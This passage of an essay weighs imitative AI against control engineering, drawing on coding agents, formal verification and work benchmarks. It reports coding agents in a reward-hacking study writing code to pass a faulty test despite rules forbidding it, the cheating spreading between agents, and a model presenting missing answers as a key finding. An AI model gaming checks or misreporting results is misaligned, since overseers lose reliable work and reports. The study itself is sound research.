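Sloman's labels mark a real difference, though Agre's complaint about flattering names seems to apply here. In the heater's rule, raising the target by one degree has the same effect on the power as lowering the measured temperature by one degree. The two numbers differ because the heater's action moves the measurement towards the target but never changes the target to match the measurement. People use "belief" and "desire" to mark a similar difference in themselves.

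Sloman gives good reasons for treating control engineering and the science of mind as one subject. Those reasons give little support to human imitation in Blackwell's sense, because a machine, like an octopus, can have an interesting control system without resembling a person. A judge in a Turing test sees only typed replies and learns little about what controls them. Blackwell doesn't appear to have answered Sloman, but his remark that closed-loop control has returned as reinforcement learning suggests that he could accept much of the argument. He presumably wouldn't conclude that a sufficiently elaborate controller has subjective experience, and Sloman's comparison doesn't establish this by itself.

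### Prediction and generality

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, joins the two kinds of AI through prediction. In *Evolutionary Transition*, his Antikythera book chapter, he argues that AI became general when developers trained language models on unlabelled text and began to use them interactively. Such models can take on a new task from a description or a few examples, without more training. He sees the progress since then as improvement by degree, like that of computers after the general-purpose ENIAC of 1945.

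Agüera y Arcas then argues that one could make a principled case for dating AGI much earlier, to the 1940s, when the first cybernetic machines learned to predict sequences. Those machines could do little. One of them, Palomilla, followed a flashlight down an MIT corridor. But he argues that training on a narrow task can produce general abilities if the model is powerful enough and the data are rich enough. A lift with a microphone, trained only to take people to the right floor, would eventually have to understand what they said.

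The lift example depends on the microphone, however. Nothing about a room's temperature would require a heater whose only input is a thermometer to learn English. Agüera y Arcas himself says that the control systems in dams and cars contain only simple, local models, which he likens to reflexes. And if a machine that follows a flashlight counts as AGI, the term is too broad to be of much use, like the official definitions of AI that included Blackwell's boiler thermostat.

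Both kinds of AI use prediction, but a gun tracker's error is the distance between a target's predicted and actual positions in the sky, while a language model's error in predicting text is a departure from what somebody wrote.

Agüera y Arcas and Blackwell both think the abilities of pretrained models come from people, but they use this point in opposite ways. The Antikythera chapter calls the models distillations of humanity's collective intelligence, and therefore human intelligence whether or not they resemble individual people. Blackwell, who attributes their abilities to other people's work, wants to know who took that work and who is selling it back.

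Defenders of AGI can make their case without appealing to human resemblance. OpenAI's charter, for example, defines AGI by its ability to outperform people at most economically valuable work, which seems closer to Lighthill's category A than to the Turing test. McCarthy's reply to Lighthill contains an early engineering argument for this kind of generality. McCarthy points out that the aircraft landing system worked so well because radio signals gave the aircraft's exact position and the runway was straight and clear. A machine landing on an unprepared dirt strip would have to find the strip by sight, tell it from a road and watch for cows, potholes and mud. Driving a car in ordinary surroundings would be harder still. Engineers can't specify every such situation in advance, so a machine that copes with unfamiliar ones would be valuable even if it didn't resemble a person.

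Lighthill answered that general methods kept performing worse than specialised ones, which was a fair summary of the evidence in 1972. Blackwell's joke about egg-laying aeroplanes doesn't address McCarthy's argument, but his case for notation is more relevant, because the user of a machine that can do many jobs needs a clear way to say which one she wants. A passenger who asks to land "somewhere near the village" may also care about avoiding the cows, which the request leaves out.

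## Whether the distinction holds for the AI systems of 2026

Coding agents, like most machines that do many jobs, have had more than one kind of training. They are language models that write, run and revise programs with little human help. Developers first train them to continue human text, then to pass tests that don't measure resemblance to people, so it isn't obvious which of Blackwell's two kinds of AI they belong to.

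### One model, two kinds of training

Suppose a developer wants a line of code for the heater described earlier. The correct line is 0.5 * (20 - T), where T is the room's temperature. An easy mistake is to write 0.5 * (T - 20), which gives more heat as the room gets warmer. Both look like something a person would write, so a model trained only on human text might produce the correct line 60% of the time and the reversed one 40% (these figures are invented).

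In the second stage the model writes the line over and over while another program tests each attempt. At 17°C the correct line returns 1.5, which earns a score of 1, and the reversed line returns −1.5, which earns 0. Training then makes the higher-scoring line more likely. In the simplest version, a single adjustable number θ sets the probability *p* of writing the correct line:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

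With a step size of 1, the average training step adds *p*(1 − *p*) to θ. When *p* is 0.6, θ is about 0.41 and the step adds 0.24, which raises *p* to about 0.66. Further steps bring *p* closer to 1.

This is a feedback loop like the heater's, except that it measures a pass rate instead of a temperature. It fits Blackwell's footnote tracing reinforcement learning to adaptive control. In use, a coding agent often runs another loop, in which it tests its code, reads the error message, changes the code and tests again.

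But the second stage would hardly work without the first. A program that typed 14 characters at random from the 95 on a keyboard would produce the correct line about once in 5 × 10²⁷ attempts. Other lines would also pass the test, but they are so rare that training would hardly ever find a success to reinforce. Training on human text first enables the model to make plausible attempts, and the second stage reinforces those that pass the test.

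Blackwell's description of language models as "purely imitative" doesn't fit a model trained in this way. He may have meant only that such models react to data without an explicit description of the problem, which is still largely right. He also said he was relatively unimpressed by the excitement over "reasoning" models, having heard for forty years that one approach or another was about to find the grail. That is a fair reason to doubt grand forecasts, but a model can fall well short of them and still do more than imitate. People wrote the tests, as Blackwell could point out, but people also wrote the heater's target, and that doesn't make the heater an imitation of a person.

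So dividing these models by method doesn't work. Dividing them by purpose isn't much better, because companies sell the same model for programming and for companionship. Dividing by how success is measured is still useful if applied to a stage of training or a task rather than the whole system. By that criterion, text prediction is imitation, training against software tests is engineering, and training on users' ratings doesn't quite fit either category.

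### Imitation with a checker

Blackwell complained that nothing in the process of imitating text checks whether the text is true. Developers can add a check from outside. The strictest kind is formal verification, in which the programmer supplies a mathematical proof that a program has a stated property and a computer checks every step of the proof.

Ordinary testing checks only some of a program's possible inputs. An eight-byte input can take about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ values, and a computer trying a million of them a second would need more than 500,000 years to try them all. A proof can cover every possible input, but producing one has always taken a lot of labour. Experts took 20 person-years to verify a single operating system kernel, seL4. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, in a project with the startup Theorem,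 proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source software libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years.

The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann had explained in *Prediction* (2025) why a model that makes things up can do this work. If it writes nonsense, "the proof checker will reject any invalid proof" and the model has to try again. The checker is a small, verified program, so a false step is very unlikely to get past it. Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was checked in the same way. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), the model worked largely on its own for 11 days and wrote 13 million lines in the proof language Lean, including 29,500 intermediate theorems. Nobody has to read all those lines, because the checker verifies the proof.

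Claude may be as indifferent to truth as Blackwell says, but the checker rejects its false steps. Engineers can therefore depend on the model and the checker together, much as a factory can use an unreliable supplier if it inspects every part.

But the checker only checks properties that somebody has stated. The security proofs described in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) cover 239 entry points in the libraries. They show that, for inputs under 64 megabytes on a modelled processor and operating system, the program will exit without a crash or a memory error. The heater program with the reversed line would satisfy a property like that and still let the room freeze. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, conclude that the bottleneck has moved from constructing proofs to specifying what to prove. They write for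 a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but the heater example suggests they are right.

Most paid work has no proof checker. In October 2025 Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents 240 real freelance projects and counts how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for its new model, Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The index compares machines with people, as the Turing test does, but its judges assess the work, so an agent gains nothing by seeming human. This rise makes it hard to hold that imitation leads nowhere useful. Still, Fable 5.2 fell short on more than half of the projects, a failure rate few clients would accept from a freelancer.

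The research group Epoch AI has a stricter test. It gives models tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and grades the results by hand against the standard it expects of its staff. A score of 100% would mean the group could safely automate the task (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). None of six models met the standard on any task (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more.

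An average of 82% can still leave faults in most attempts. If a task has ten requirements and a model has an independent 82% chance of meeting each one, it will meet all ten only about 14% of the time, and somebody has to find the faults in the other attempts. However, Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the collection because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, so the finding that no model meets the standard on any task depends partly on which tasks are left.

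One of the failures Hong and colleagues describe is close to what Blackwell had in mind. GPT-6 Astra was running a pilot experiment on other models and set their text limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. A proof checker would not have helped, because the mistake was in the design of the experiment. Another language model might not have helped much either, since Hong and colleagues found that the models preferred their own output to better work by people.

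### More code, and who reads it

Coding agents also bear on Blackwell's claim about priorities, that imitation draws effort away from better ways for people to instruct computers. This claim could hold even if imitation produces useful tools, as the evidence suggests it does. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier. They chose the earlier year because many developers who appear not to use AI may be using it privately.

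The study covers three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that complete a task alone. The table shows the estimated effect of adopting all three.

| What the researchers counted | Multiple of the level without AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes offered for review) | 2.5 |
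| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, thus rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. The researchers' explanation is that people still have to review the code and launch the product. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A simplified version of their model, with one stage and equal weights, shows how strong this effect is. If *C* is the amount of code and *H* the human effort spent on reviewing it, then

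output = (½*C*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

When *C* and *H* are both 1, output is 1. Doubling the code raises output to 1.21, and unlimited code raises it only to 1.26. But once code is plentiful, doubling the amount reviewers can review doubles output. This is a better economic argument for notation than any Blackwell gives, because a notation that people can read twice as fast has much the same effect as twice as many reviewers.

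Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't. Either many of the apps are poor or people need longer to find them, and the data don't show which. The study leaves out most software that companies write for their own use, where the gains could be larger.

More software doesn't necessarily bring the understanding and control that Blackwell wants. Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, says that coding agents leave "a hole in our understanding" of the programs they write. But he thinks this is one reason engineers have become interested in formal verification, and that the agents also make it easier. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, agrees that AI has brought the subject into the mainstream and says that the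 number of startups in it has soared. Although both are enthusiasts describing their own field, imitative AI seems to have created demand for formal specification, which is a descriptive method in Blackwell's sense.

The programmer Blaine Hansen is less hopeful that the models will do the rest. In *To save software engineering from LLMs, we need a mainstream verifiable language* (2026), he dismisses as "pure cope" the idea that people could rely on verified code without understanding its fundamentals. He says existing tools are too hard to use and understand, and that working engineers need a language in which they can reason about proofs. Blackwell would presumably agree and want the same for people who aren't engineers.

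For the resident with the cold bathroom, this could be an improvement. An agent could write a new heating schedule along with a proof that no room will fall below 16°C. She would only need to read the statement of what was proved, not the schedule or the proof. If she can't read that statement either, she again has to trust a chatbot. Blackwell warns that "agentic AI", which treats a person's prompt as a program, could hand more power to totalitarians behind "a façade of statistical consensus". He offers no evidence for this, but a smaller version of the worry is hard to dismiss. When the resident asks for a cooler bedroom at night, the model has to interpret "cooler" and "night", and the company that trains it influences that interpretation in every home that uses it.

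None of this shows what would have happened without chatbots. Companies have invested heavily in language models, but the appeal of human likeness may not be the reason. A firm that pays for a coding agent wants working code and might pay just as much if the agent didn't chat. Excitement about human-like machines may also have attracted the money for the early models that led to coding agents, in which case investment in imitation would have produced useful tools. Demirer and colleagues weren't trying to find out whether money or researchers left programming languages for chatbots.

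### Badly stated goals

Some people fear that AI will cause human extinction. Blackwell's distinction is a good reason to doubt that a machine will come to resent people or want to rule them, because better performance at a task doesn't give a machine human motives. But the distinction doesn't answer every version of the fear, because one version comes from control engineering.

In *God and Golem, Inc* (1964), Wiener defines learning without reference to minds. A system turns incoming messages into outgoing ones, and it learns if it adjusts this process to do better by some "criterion of merit". His example is a program by A. L. Samuel of IBM that improved at checkers through its own experience. In checkers the criterion is winning, which is easy to state. For most human purposes the criterion is much harder to state, and the definition does not guarantee that it is what people want.

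Wiener feared machines that would follow instructions literally, and he compared them to the magic in legends, which grants a wish exactly as worded. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a couple wish for £200 and receive it as compensation when their son is killed in a factory accident.

The heater's target is, strictly, a thermometer reading of 20°C. The heater has only one possible action, so it can reach that target only by warming the air around the thermometer. A machine with many possible actions might put a candle next to the thermometer and leave the room cold, and its measured error would be zero. The same badly stated target therefore becomes more dangerous as the machine becomes more capable, whether or not the machine resembles a person.

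Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, shows something like this in coding agents. In 17 experiments, he gave 20,111 agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. An agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault, but the instructions forbade writing code just to pass the faulty test. Vaid calls such code cheating, though the word need not imply a guilty mind.

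When agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% of them cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 94% cheated if the record showed that a teammate's cheat had passed, against 4% if it contained only honest work. Sometimes a single sentence in the instructions was enough. When agents working alone were told that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated. Among agents in teams with an empty record and no such sentence, 4 of 68 did.

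These agents had an external checker, and their success was measured as an engineer would measure it, by whether the code passes. The checker was wrong, and many agents followed it instead of the written rule. Software tests can therefore give agents a regard for truth only as far as the tests are sound, a more serious limitation than it is for a small, verified proof checker.

Human likeness may also have played a part. Vaid expected the cheating to spread because people break rules more readily when they see others do it with approval, and language models learn from human text. In one experiment, he added a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance of the cheat. Copying fell from 96% to 68%, although the code shown was the same, so approval seems to matter. But 68% is still high, which fits a simpler explanation, that the record gave the agents working code. If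 Vaid's explanation is even partly right, imitating humans can make a badly stated target more dangerous, because the system also picks up the human habit of following others who break rules with approval.

The results also varied widely between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat. In networks of 256 agents, cheating reached 30% after three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but 12% when they posted warnings. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of his experiments, and every task was a programming problem, so the results are weak evidence of how often such cheating starts in ordinary use.

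We can conclude even less from them about extinction. A badly stated goal would lead to catastrophe only if the machine could act on a very large scale and people failed to correct it in time. A sceptic can dispute either condition, and the failures that Epoch AI found in open-ended work are some reason to doubt that the models it tested could act on that scale. But these doubts are about what machines can do, and the distinction between control engineering and human imitation doesn't settle them. An engineer who took Wiener's warning seriously would ask what else the machine could do to change its measurement, and how quickly somebody could switch it off.
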